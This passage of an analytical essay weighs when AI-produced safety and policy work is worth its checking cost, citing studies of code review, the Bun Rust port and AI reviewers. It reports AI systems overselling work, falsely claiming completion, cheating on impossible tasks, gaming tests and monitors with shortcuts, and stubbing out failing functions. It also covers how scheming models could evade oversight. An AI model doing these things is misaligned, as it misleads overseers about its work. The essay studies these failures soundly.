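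Greenblatt attributes this to the AI's ability to write its own tests and then spend a huge amount of time improving its work against them. If it makes a bad decision, a test fails and it tries something else. When a check takes little effort, developers can use it in training and the AI can use it while working.

Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thinks would take people 3 to 30 years of work. After one or two hours of written guidance from him, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code quality was low. On an AI research task where progress depended on good ideas, it did between a few days and a little over a week of work. Greenblatt doesn't reveal what the tasks were, so outsiders can't check these figures.

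His second post, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, reports that on large tasks that are hard to check, the AI systems he used often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. In one case, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running several operations at once. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but didn't make the program use them, so the existing tests still ran the old code and passed. When he asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't. The question took seconds to ask and exposed a failure that the tests had missed.

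These are one researcher's impressions, mostly of two models that newer ones have since replaced. Greenblatt says he uses AI on unusually difficult tasks with little supervision, where he expects such problems to be more common. He also says some people have told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells less. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking may not be much easier than producing. Writing policy memos is more like those tasks than writing patches is.

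Some measurements support this. Bowkis and colleagues cite AI developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, but they show what a system may do when it can't succeed but can still appear to.

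The patch and citation results come from tasks closer to ordinary work. The AI-written patches usually stopped the original attack but were often wrong in other ways, and the links in the research reports worked more often than the claims were accurate. In both cases, the AI did best on the part that took the least effort to check. Those parts may also be easier to do, so this doesn't prove that AI does better work because the work is easy to check.

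GPT-5.5's results on GDPval are evidence on the other side. It matched or beat professionals on 85% of the tasks, many of which involve writing documents that no program can mark right or wrong. Bowkis and colleagues also cite an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests that training on an ever wider set of tasks, most of them verifiable, will carry over to the rest. They answer that models do well at fuzzy tasks such as writing because people can give reliable feedback on them. Success there is weak evidence about tasks on which human feedback is unreliable. GDPval doesn't settle this, because its scores come from expert graders, who would miss the same errors as other expert readers.

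Forecasting is the clearest exception to the pattern. The group can't check the 2028 forecast in time to use it, yet AI forecasters are close to the best humans on questions that resolve within months. Greenblatt's first post helps explain this by separating tasks that the AI can check for itself while working, tasks that only the developer can readily check during training, and tasks that are hard for both to check. Short-horizon forecasts belong in the middle group, because a developer can train on thousands of questions whose answers are already known. So p depends mainly on how easily the developer and the AI can check that kind of work, while V/P measures how easily the user can. The two are usually correlated, but a team should ask about both.

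### What follows for the ratio

If tasks with low ratios also tend to have a high p and a high d, the ratio is a better guide at the low end than the arithmetic alone implies, and a worse guide at the high end. The table shows two tasks that each take ten hours by hand, with invented but plausible values.

| | Cheap to check | Expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Verification ratio (V/P) | 0.05 | 0.5 |
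| Success probability (p) | 95% | 60% |
| Detection rate (d) | 98% | 50% |
| Outputs accepted, per 100 | 95.1 | 80 |
| Faulty outputs accepted, per 100 | 0.1 | 20 |

The second task has ten times the ratio of the first but lets through 200 times as many faulty outputs, so comparing only their ratios would badly understate the difference between them.

The team would also have trouble discovering this from its own records. In the log for the second task, reviewers accepted 80% of outputs, so the team would probably put p at 80% instead of 60%. If the check caught only 20% of faults, reviewers would accept 92%, and the AI would look even better. The team would overestimate its time savings as well. At five hours to check each output and ten hours to redo each rejected one, it spends an average of seven hours per task instead of ten, but two of the three hours saved come from accepting faulty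 work that it should have redone.

A low ratio is reassuring only if the check covers what matters. A test that just replays the original attack on a patch gives a very low ratio and a high pass rate, but it lets many wrong patches through.

### Checks that wear out

A check can also become less reliable over time, because developers train AI systems to pass checks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that every check only approximates what people want. People often can't fully state what they want until a failure shows them what they left out. A model rewarded for passing a fixed check learns both to do what people want and to exploit the gap between the check and what they want. As the model improves, a growing share of its success can come from exploiting that gap.

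The Qwen team measured this on three versions of a benchmark of real software problems. They trained one model on test results alone and another with a monitor that penalised shortcuts in how the model reached its answers. On average, the first passed the tests on about 69% of problems and the second on about 61%, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the first. But the monitor flagged the first model's passes on 29% of problems as the product of shortcuts, which leaves 40% solved properly, compared with more than 60% for the second model. The true difference may be smaller, because the same monitor was used in training and scoring, and the second model could have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise.

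The team concludes that no fixed check will stay effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checks. For this reason, the team updated the monitor's list of shortcuts throughout training. They also describe a trade-off that bears on V. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool but cover only a small part of what people want, while expert review covers much more but can't be done cheaply at scale. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, also finds that verifying an agent's work is often a bigger obstacle than the limits of its abilities.

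A check should stay reliable for longer if no developer has trained a model against it. A safety team that buys access to a model doesn't train it, but developers do train on tests and on human approval, the two checks that most teams use. If a team's rejection rate falls from 11% to 3% with a new model, the team can't tell from that figure whether the AI is making fewer mistakes or its reviewers are catching fewer of them. To find out more, the team can plant errors again, including some copied from subtle faults that earlier reviews missed, and keep those cases away from the developer.

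## What does a task-by-task rule leave out?

A safety team that ranks tasks by V/P can choose badly even with reliable checks and good estimates of V and P for every task, because the hours a task would take by hand are a poor measure of its value.

### Value

Task A would take ten hours to do by hand and one hour to check. The team would give up ten hours of other work to have it done. They would give up 200 hours for Task B, which might be a patch for a flaw that exposes the company's trained models.

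| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost (P) | 10 hours | 8 hours |
| Verification cost (V) | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Verification ratio (V/P) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Value | 10 hours | 200 hours |
| Value per hour of checking | 10 | 50 |

The ratio ranks A well ahead of B. But a team with 40 hours for checking, and plenty of tasks of both kinds, would get 400 hours' worth of results from A and 2,000 from B.

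A team that is short of checking time should rank tasks by p × value / V, which allows for failures. Ranking by V/P gives the same order if every task has the same p, checking hours are the only limit, and value is proportional to P. Then p × value is the same multiple of P for every task, so the task with the lowest V/P also returns the most value per hour of checking. The assumption about value is the hardest to defend. It may roughly hold for a firm that bills by the hour, but safety work isn't priced that way. A one-line change can fix a dangerous vulnerability, and a forty-hour memo is worth nothing if it arrives after the vote it was meant to inform.

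Nobody can estimate these values precisely, but a rough guess is often enough. B still ranks above A unless its true value is below 40 hours, a fifth of the estimate.

The ratio is still useful for deciding how to do a task. If we ignore briefing time, an hour spent checking AI attempts at a task returns p × value / V, and an hour spent doing the task by hand returns value / P. Checking returns more exactly when V/P is below p, whatever the task's value. With p at 80%, B returns 40 hours of value per hour when delegated and 25 when done by hand, so the team should delegate it. But A returns only 8 when delegated, so even doing B by hand is a better use of an expert's hour than checking A, although A has a much better ratio.

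### Work nobody would do by hand

The time-saving formula assumes that someone would otherwise do the task. In its August 2025 *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic found that 27% of the work its staff did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise, including exploratory projects and nice-to-have tools. That figure is rough because respondents chose from 20-point bands, such as 20–40%, and were guessing what they would have done without the tool.

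Delegation saves no hours on work that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose an analyst asks an AI for a dashboard that would have taken 40 hours to build but is worth only 6 hours to her team. It takes 4 hours to check and has a 90% chance of being usable. By the formula, she saves 0.9 × 40 − 4, or 32 hours. Her actual gain is 0.9 × 6 − 4, or 1.4 hours, and an hour and a half spent briefing the AI would more than cancel it.

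Some valuable safety work also never gets done because it would take too long. Reading 5,000 old incident reports for early signs of a problem might take 2,500 hours and be worth only 300. If an AI system picks out 200 reports that an analyst can read in 100 hours, the work becomes worthwhile, provided the system doesn't miss too many of the important ones. The ratio of checking time to production time is then 0.04, but a lower ratio wouldn't necessarily mean the work was more valuable. If there were 10,000 old reports and the system picked out the same 200, the ratio would halve and the results would be worth no more than before.

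### A threshold set by value

Catalini and colleagues make value part of the decision in their model of a whole economy. They give every task two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × outcome delay / expert's experience

Knowledge includes public information and a firm's private data. The wait for an outcome ranges from milliseconds, for a program that won't compile, to years, for a venture capital investment. Experience makes checking easier because an expert can often foresee an outcome without waiting for it.

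A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the wage a person would earn for it. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than its verification budget, which is the most it would pay for safety, or the task's economic value. This second condition does not depend on P. The two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
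|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The small, well-tested patch belongs in the safe industrial zone. The forecast for 2028 is probably in the runaway risk zone, because an AI system can produce it for a few dollars but nobody can score it for two years. Catalini and colleagues think most work with multi-year consequences, including government economic policy, is in that zone. They expect firms to use AI for such work anyway, since the firms gain from the output while others bear much of the harm.

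Because the two conditions are separate, a task can meet both and still cost more to delegate to AI than to give to a person. Suppose a person would charge $1,000 for a task, an AI system charges $10, checking costs $2,000, and the task is worth $5,000. The task meets both conditions, but using AI would cost $2,010, about twice what the person would charge, assuming her work needs no check. V/P is still needed because the verification budget shows only whether a checked output is worth having, not whether AI is the better way to get it.

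Catalini and colleagues chose their model's cost formulas rather than estimating them from data, and they take the wage, the budget and the growth of computing power as given. In their formula, the cost of automating every task falls towards zero as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying depends on human experience. These assumptions come close to guaranteeing a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can check.

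Multiplying by the outcome delay is also questionable. With the same wage and experience, a forecast that resolves in two years costs 730 times as much to verify as one that resolves in a day, although scoring either takes minutes. Catalini and colleagues reason that the checker remains liable until the outcome is known. That liability is a cost to an insurer or an investor, but it takes none of a reviewer's time, so a team planning its reviewers' hours should keep V and outcome delay separate.

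The core model also judges each task separately, so whether a task is affordable to check doesn't depend on how many others are waiting. Catalini and colleagues add the shortage of reviewers only in an extension, which they sketch but don't fully work out. They argue that firms will have to check samples of AI work, because firms can add AI labour as fast as they can buy computers, while experts take years to train. An expert's pay may also rise faster than her speed. If she has four times the experience of a colleague and works four times as fast but earns eight times as much, each of her checks costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues expect such experts to work where failure is expensive for the firm, as in health care or finance. If they are right, work whose failures mostly hurt people outside the firm, including much AI safety work, will get fewer experts than it needs.

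### When reviewers run out of time

Once reviewers are fully booked, an hour spent checking one task is an hour they can't spend checking another. While tasks like B are waiting, an hour spent checking A gains 10 hours of value but gives up 50. A's ratio doesn't reflect this loss because it is the same as it was when the reviewers were idle.

The best evidence on what happens at that point comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A merged pull request is a proposed code change that has become part of the program.

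He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. They compared developers with their own earlier work and with colleagues in the same month, and attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to AI. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI tools. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

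| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 changes in the earlier period, there were about 310 in the later one. By these shares, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, and the number that received a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. So reviewers did somewhat more careful work in total, but not nearly enough to keep up with the extra volume. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers could physically comment on more than three a month, so they may have lacked time, or nobody may have asked them to comment more.

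The company's quality measures hardly moved. He and colleagues describe the merge rate, the share of pull requests that the company accepted, as essentially flat. The share of reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. If less review let in many more faults, we might expect these figures to show it.

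The merge rate is very weak evidence, because it depends on how many faulty changes reviewers catch. If 85% of changes are sound and reviewers catch 60% of the faulty ones, they accept 91% of all changes, and 6% of all changes are faulty ones that got through. If the sound share falls to 80% and reviewers catch only 45% of the faulty changes, they still accept 91%, but now 11% of all changes are faulty ones that got through. The merge rate can therefore stay flat while more faulty changes get through. The actual rate wasn't quite flat either. He and colleagues mention in a footnote that it drifted down from 91% to 85%. Reviewers may have rejected more bad work, or developers may have abandoned more experiments.

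Reverts are better evidence, because they happen after review. A large rise in faults that break a program would probably have shown up there. But the share of changes reverted held steady while the volume of changes tripled, so there were about three times as many reverts. A fault also leads to a revert only if someone notices it, and the file-name flaw could go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality and that they can't rule out some harm. That seems right for ordinary bugs, but the figures provide almost no evidence either way about security flaws.

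Other studies disagree about how projects use the review time they have. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical open-source project merges almost nothing without review. Among the projects that do skip reviews, the share of AI agents' changes merged unreviewed was 69% for tests, 41% for reorganised code and 25% for bug fixes. That looks like sensible triage by risk, and it counts against the idea that reviewers give up. But *On Autopilot?* (2026), also about open-source projects, found that most changes people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. It also found that contributors with little stake in the code got less scrutiny than core members, whereas sensible triage would give them more.

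The evidence on speed is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes were merged faster than human ones on average, though changes from four of the five agents drew more comments. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. Agents' changes may be merged faster in open source because agents get easier tasks there.

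Martin Monperrus, in an essay on reviewing AI output, concludes that people should never check what AI produces, because AI output is effectively infinite and people's capacity to check it is not. He is right about that imbalance, but a team decides how many tasks to start. If it has 40 hours for checking and each output needs four, it can commission ten outputs and leave the other tasks undone. If it commissions a hundred, it will have to leave ninety unchecked or check them all badly. Using AI to check the outputs can fail if both systems make the same mistakes.

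### People learn to check by producing

The adviser who knew the field needed 14 hours to check the minister's memo, and the newcomer needed 65. The adviser got her knowledge partly by writing memos. If AI systems write them from now on, the next adviser may never acquire that knowledge, and V will rise.

Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". In their core model, experience grows with hours of hands-on work and deliberate practice, and a fixed share of it fades each year, so it levels off at the yearly hours divided by that share. For example, someone who practises 1,000 hours a year and loses 10% of her experience each year levels off at 10,000 hours. If AI takes over most of the work and she practises only 300 hours a year, her experience eventually falls to 3,000 hours. After five years it is still about 7,200, and by their formula checking costs 38% more than it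 did, a rise slow enough to be easy to miss in annual figures.

The model assumes that hours spent checking add nothing to experience, which is surely too strong. He and colleagues cite research showing that code review spreads knowledge among developers, and an adviser who studied fifty AI-written memos would learn a lot about incident reporting. It is less clear whether she would learn to notice what all fifty left out.

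Lost skill can do damage even if V stays the same. If the reviewer of the ten-hour task catches only 80% of faults instead of 90%, delegating stops being worthwhile at about half the loss per missed error, even though the ratio doesn't change.

There is decent evidence that delegating hinders learning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes randomised experiments in which Shen and Tamkin had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI were not significantly faster on average, and they understood concepts less well. They also did worse at reading code and debugging, which are most of what a patch reviewer does.

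How people use AI seems to matter. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports, apparently from the same research, that learners who had AI write their code scored 17% lower on comprehension, while those who asked it about concepts did well. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for signs of AI use in competitive programmers' practice records, such as more problems solved at the first attempt. Users with stronger signs tended to improve more slowly, except for those on elite contest rosters. This is a correlation, and the signs are indirect, since practising on easier problems might produce them too.

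*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and employment, summarises a study of 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub that used Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 as a natural experiment. Less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code once they lost access, while experienced ones became slightly slower on routine tasks. This shows that the tool was hurting beginners' work at the time. It doesn't show what they would have learned over several years, and today's tools are far better.

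However, MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about Catalini's research, suggests that practising with AI could compress years of experience into months. This is plausible when the learner gets quick, accurate feedback, for example by practising on patches with known faults, but the release offers no data.

None of these studies followed experienced reviewers for years to see whether they got worse at finding errors, so the case for concern is much stronger for beginners than for established experts. A team can give beginners some of the tasks that the rule would delegate to AI. Delegating and checking the ten-hour task takes 3.8 hours on average, so doing it by hand takes about six hours longer. Twenty such tasks a year would add about 125 hours, plus the extra time beginners need, which seems worthwhile if the team will need another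 competent reviewer in five years.

### Other criteria for choosing problems

Researchers who ask which alignment problems to hand to AI have proposed criteria besides ease of checking, and several apply to other safety work. One criterion in *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* is whether a problem splits into short sub-problems, which helps because AI systems fail more often on long tasks. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of completing a hundred-hour task but an 80% chance on each of ten ten-hour pieces. If people redo whatever fails, they do 70 hours of work on average for the whole task and 20 for the pieces. Splitting is then worthwhile if dividing the task, fitting the pieces together and any extra checking take less than 50 hours. A list of two hundred security holes is already split, but a policy memo is harder to split because the recommendation depends on all the evidence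 at once.

A related criterion is whether many AI agents can work on the problem at the same time. They can write independent patches in parallel, but if a problem has one central obstacle, the other work has to wait until someone removes it. Parallel work gains the most from cheap AI labour, but all the outputs reach the reviewers together, so if a team has few reviewers, its output grows much more slowly than its number of agents.

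*Desiderata* also discusses how easily work on a problem can look like progress when it isn't. Its example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Researchers could get interesting-looking results by explaining 40–60% of some behaviour, when the understanding that mattered might have required 99% or more. Every result could be correct without the field making progress. A group that commissions hundreds of forecasts on easy questions because those forecasts score well could make the same mistake, and checking each forecast wouldn't reveal it.

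Two more criteria are how quickly the work helps with the final problem, which is part of its value, and whether AI companies would recognise its worth. The second matters because the companies may control most of the AI labour. A problem whose solutions outsiders could easily check may still get no attention if the companies don't see why it matters.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* turns criteria like these into scores by rating ten research areas on seven weighted factors. Clear feedback has a weight of 2.5, as does the extent to which more labour, rather than more computing power, would help. Task length has a weight of 1, and the availability of training data has 0.2. Alignment theory, the mathematical and conceptual side of the field, scores 1.38 out of 10 for feedback but 10 for labour, since it needs hardly any computing. The five safety areas average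 5.21, compared with 6.45 for the five areas that make AI more capable.

The post's purpose is to forecast which areas AI will speed up first, not to decide what people should delegate. Its estimates are also rough, since they rest on about a week's work and combine the post's own ratings with ratings from AI models. But asking about labour is useful, because saving a project's staff a hundred hours won't finish it any sooner if it is waiting for computing time or for a ministry to release its records.

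A reader suggested also asking whether an area needs quantity more than quality. In some work, a hundred mediocre attempts do no harm and one good one justifies the rest. In a search for security holes, for example, false reports do little harm if there aren't too many of them, because each takes only minutes to dismiss. But a minister needs one good memo, and a hundred mediocre ones would only give her adviser more to read.

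## What can be done with work that is expensive to check?

A team can often reduce V with work it does before the AI starts. That applies both to the adviser who would need 14 hours to check a memo and to the maintainers who would need 14 hours to check a change to authentication code.

### Preparing the check in advance

Some work becomes easier to check if the checker prepares in advance, which Wei calls front-loading. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition maths problem at a glance, and a programmer with enough test cases can judge a piece of code without reading it. Preparation sometimes helps less. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous ones is useful, but a name missing from the list might still be right, and somebody has to look it up.

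The preparation takes human time, so it belongs in V. If it takes K hours and serves n outputs, and each output then takes V₁ hours to check, the full cost per output is

V = K/n + V₁

Suppose the maintainers spend 20 hours listing who should be refused access and turning the list into tests, and that this cuts the time to check each authentication change from 14 hours to 6. For a single change, V rises from 14 hours to 26. The preparation saves time overall from the third change onwards, since 20 hours divided by a saving of 8 is 2.5. Over ten changes, V averages 8 hours per change and the ratio falls from 0.88 to 0.5. The AI's failed attempts count towards n, the number of changes checked, because someone has to check them too, so the preparation starts saving time sooner with an unreliable model. It takes longer to save time, or never does, if the login system changes so often that the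 tests go out of date.

Preparation helps less with a one-off memo. Before opening the draft, the adviser could list the options and objections that a good memo must cover. This would keep the draft from influencing her list, but it would take about as long as looking for omissions afterwards, so V wouldn't fall. If the ministry wanted a dozen memos on AI incidents, one list might serve several of them. The newcomer would have to do the 40 hours of reading before writing the list.

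### What checked the Bun port

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner isn't neutral, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an unreleased Anthropic model, but *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the checking in unusual detail.

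Bun had long suffered from memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, rejects most such errors. The Zig version had 535,496 lines. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once for 11 days, and the finished change added just over a million lines, far more than one person could read in that time.

The most important check was Bun's existing test suite. Bun's developers had written it in TypeScript, rather than Zig or Rust, so the same tests could run against the Rust version. On one Linux system they make nearly 1.4 million separate comparisons. Sumner accepted the port after confirming that the tests were really running and that every test passed on every platform. The compiler provided another check, two AI reviewers read each piece of code, and Sumner read much of it himself beside the Zig original.

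Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, or about 5,400 hours. If he worked 12 hours a day for the 11 days, V was about 130 hours and the ratio was 0.024. That leaves out the cost of running the AI, which is usually small but was about $165,000 here. At $100 an hour, that equals 1,650 hours of an engineer's time, which raises the ratio to about a third. The 0.024 also leaves out the time spent writing the tests. If they had taken 10,000 hours (an invented figure) and all of those hours were counted toward the port, the ratio would be nearly 2, even without the AI's running cost. Bun needs the tests anyway, so those hours don't have to be counted, but a project without tests couldn't use Sumner's method at such a low ratio.

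Andrew Kelley leads the Zig project, so he has a stake too. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust these tests to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed code when they missed so many in the Zig version. "Unreviewed" is too strong, given the AI reviewers and Sumner's own reading, but the question is good. Passing the tests shows that the new version behaves like the old one in the cases tested. Tests often miss memory errors, so Sumner relied on the compiler for those. Its guarantees cover only code outside the blocks that programmers mark as "unsafe", which make up about 4% of the Rust code.

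Some faults escaped both checks. Sumner reports 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the port and broke after it. In one, the Zig code added a file to a list inside a statement that runs in every version of the program. The matching Rust statement looks almost the same, but the compiler drops it from the version that users receive, so the step worked in the developers' test builds but not in the released program. Sumner says he has fixed all 19 and that the new version fixes 128 bugs found in the last Zig release, but nobody knows how many undiscovered faults remain in either version.

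He also released the port gradually. It went into a preview version first, and Anthropic's Claude Code began using it in June. A month later Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, which confirms that the port was running on users' machines. Gradual release lowers L because users notice broken features and the developers repair them. It protects much less against flaws like the file-name one, which an attacker might notice first.

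### Certificates and proofs

A team can also require the AI to supply evidence that is quick to test. With a patch, the AI can include an input that triggers the fault in the old version but not in the new one. With a memo, it can quote the passage behind each claim, which might cut the time to confirm 30 citations from five hours to two. The adviser still has to open some of the sources to check that the quotations are real and in context. Even then, she learns only that a source makes the claim, and other sources may contradict it.

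A formal proof is the strongest certificate. If an AI system does the tedious work of writing one and a computer checks it, a person has to check only the specification, the precise statement of what the program must do. Rust's compiler does something similar for one narrow property. Programmers label how long each piece of memory stays in use, and the compiler confirms that the code respects the labels.

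For the file-name flaw, the specification might be a single sentence stating that the program never opens a file outside a given folder. A proof would cover every possible input, which no set of tests can do. But a program that opens no files also satisfies that sentence, so the engineer needs another one specifying which requests must succeed. She also has to make sure the specification deals with links inside the folder that lead outside it. Checking all this might take a few hours, which could be worthwhile for a program that guards a company's trained models.

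The specification for authentication code is the long list of who may do what, so Wentworth's objection that writing a specification takes as much work as writing the code is nearly right in this case. A memo's recommendation can't be proved correct, because nobody can state in advance, in terms a computer could check, what would make it correct.

### Splitting the task

Part of a task may be easy to check even if the whole is not. In the earlier estimate, the adviser who knew the field needed 32 hours to write the memo by hand. She could have the AI gather the evidence, decide on the recommendation herself, and have the AI write the memo from her outline.

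| Part | Done by | Hours by hand | Her hours if she splits the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and read the evidence | AI | 16 | 10 |
| Decide what to recommend | Adviser | 4 | 4 |
| Write the memo | AI | 12 | 3 |
| Total | | 32 | 17 |

The ten hours cover the sources, the figures and the search for missing material. If the AI fails at each of its parts one time in ten and she redoes the failed part, she spends just under 20 hours on average. Delegating the whole memo needs only 14 hours of checking, but at a 60% success rate she would spend about 27 hours on average, including rewrites. The split also leaves the recommendation to her. These estimates depend on the AI being more reliable on the narrower parts, which the adviser should test before she relies on it.

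Splitting a task can hide errors where the pieces join. In the Bun port, Claude translated the files one by one, and two reviewers checked each translation. Sumner writes that at that point "absolutely none of it worked". After he had the files sorted into packages that could fit together, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. When he asked Claude to get all the packages to compile, it replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. This met the instruction but defeated its purpose, so he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

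The compiler found the 16,000 errors with almost no human effort, but no similar tool exists for checking a memo. Suppose one AI agent finds that reporting an incident costs a developer $50,000, counting only serious incidents that need a full investigation. Another finds that developers have 400 incidents a year, counting near misses. Both figures are correct and well sourced. Multiplying them gives the memo a yearly cost of $20 million, but only 40 of the incidents are serious, so the true cost is closer to $2 million. An adviser who checked each figure against its source would miss the error.

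This kind of error can appear wherever pieces depend on the same definition or assumption and nobody checks the whole. Ten pieces form 45 pairs that might conflict, and comparing them takes 7.5 hours at ten minutes a pair. Twenty pieces form 190 pairs, which take nearly 32 hours. That time should be included in V. The adviser can reduce it by settling the definitions before anyone starts and by dividing the work into fewer, larger pieces.

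### AI reviewers

Another way to save human time is to have one AI system review another's work. In the Bun port, the reviewing copy of Claude saw only the proposed change, without the reasoning behind it, and was told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to another component and then released the memory while that component was still using it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but the reviewer explained the fault and how to fix it.

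Sumner says the reviewers caught many bugs before the merge but gives no count, so we can't work out a detection rate from his account. Other evidence suggests that AI reviewers are weakest at noticing what is missing. In OpenAI's benchmark audit, for example, the automated agents were much less likely than the engineers to flag tests that check too little. AI reviewers may also favour work like their own, as GDPval's automated grader seemed to.

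An AI reviewer would add little if it missed the same errors as the AI that did the work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives reasons to expect this, since AI agents often share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and research outputs share assumptions and methods. The Bun regression that vanished from the released program fits this explanation, because the same model wrote and reviewed the code. But the two statements looked so alike that a human reader might have missed the error too.

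Shared errors matter most when a team adds reviewers to be safe. Suppose each AI reviewer catches 70% of faults. The middle column of the table assumes that the reviewers miss faults independently. The last column assumes that the reviewers all use the same model, which cannot detect a fifth of the faults, and that each reviewer independently has an 87.5% chance of catching any other fault.

| AI reviewers | Faults caught if they miss independently | Faults caught if a fifth are invisible to all |
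|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 79% |
| 3 | 97% | 80% |

The two cases look identical with one reviewer, but with three, a team that assumed the reviewers were independent would be badly overconfident. Suppose that, for the ten-hour task with an 80% success rate, a person spends half an hour reading the reviewers' reports and does no other checking. If three reviewers caught 97% of faults, delegating would be worthwhile up to a loss of about 1,400 hours per missed fault. If they caught 80%, the limit would be about 200 hours.

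Christiano's point about confirming flaws is the best argument for counting AI reviews as verification. The reviewers can search for hours at little cost, and the producing system can fix the flaws they find before a person looks at the work, which raises p. The argument against is that a team learns very little from the reviewers' approval, as from any search that finds nothing, unless it knows how often they miss flaws.

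A team can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some, which should include mistakes that the same model made in the past and that people caught. If the reviewers catch 90% of the invented errors and 55% of the model's own, the team should use 55% for d. A reviewer from a different developer may share fewer of the model's errors, but the team should test this too, because developers train on much the same text.

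AI systems can also help a person check work, for example by arguing opposite sides of a question. The newcomer at the ministry could ask one system to defend a three-day reporting deadline and another to defend fifteen, and might hear about options that the memo left out. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith doubts that such methods can make up for missing expertise. He suspects that a large team of ordinary online workers would fail to judge new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics, even if they split up the work and listened to AI systems debate it.

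### Checking the system instead of the output

Carlsmith also distinguishes two ways to decide whether a string theory textbook is accurate. A reader can study its claims (output-focused evaluation) or look at the professors' reputations and the peer review behind it (process-focused evaluation).

People usually mix the two. A detective may believe a detailed and consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one. The same alibi from something far more intelligent than a person would be much weaker evidence. A manager's review may catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss bugs he is trying to hide, so it works only if she has reason to trust him. The adviser gets evidence of a junior analyst's trustworthiness with little extra effort, over years of working together, but has to gather it deliberately for an AI system.

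Researchers can study how an AI's performance changes as tasks get harder, to estimate how well it does work that people can't check. If people can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third, they can train an AI on the first level and test it on the second, which gives some evidence about how it would do on the third. Researchers can also try to examine the model's internal reasoning. Both methods fail if the AI is scheming, because it could behave well on the problems that people can check and badly on the rest.

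Process checking takes a lot of time up front, but that time can be spread over many outputs. Suppose the ministry has the system write 20 memos on questions its experts already know well, and the experts spend 14 hours checking each one, or 280 hours in total. If the results support 100 later memos, that adds 2.8 hours to each, and a four-hour reading of each memo brings V to 6.8 hours instead of 14. But 20 memos are weak evidence. If 18 pass, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, and, as with forecasting records, a new model version or an unfamiliar kind of question makes the figure less relevant.

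How much a team needs process checking depends on how well people can judge the outputs. Carlsmith puts research into three groups, from easiest to hardest to evaluate:

- "Number-go-up" work has a clear measure, and the evaluator only has to see whether it improved.
- "Normal science" includes biology, physics and mathematics. Judging it takes skill, but experiments or formal methods help to settle disagreements.
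- "Conceptual research" has neither, so people can only think about it and argue. His examples include philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate.

By this scheme, a patch for a crash belongs near the top. Forecasts that resolve within months come close to number-go-up work because they can be scored, but the forecast for 2028 is partly futurism. People can check the memo's sources like ordinary research, but its recommendation is political argument. The scheme orders work by how people can evaluate it, not by how hard it is to produce, and Carlsmith accepts that the ordering is simplified.

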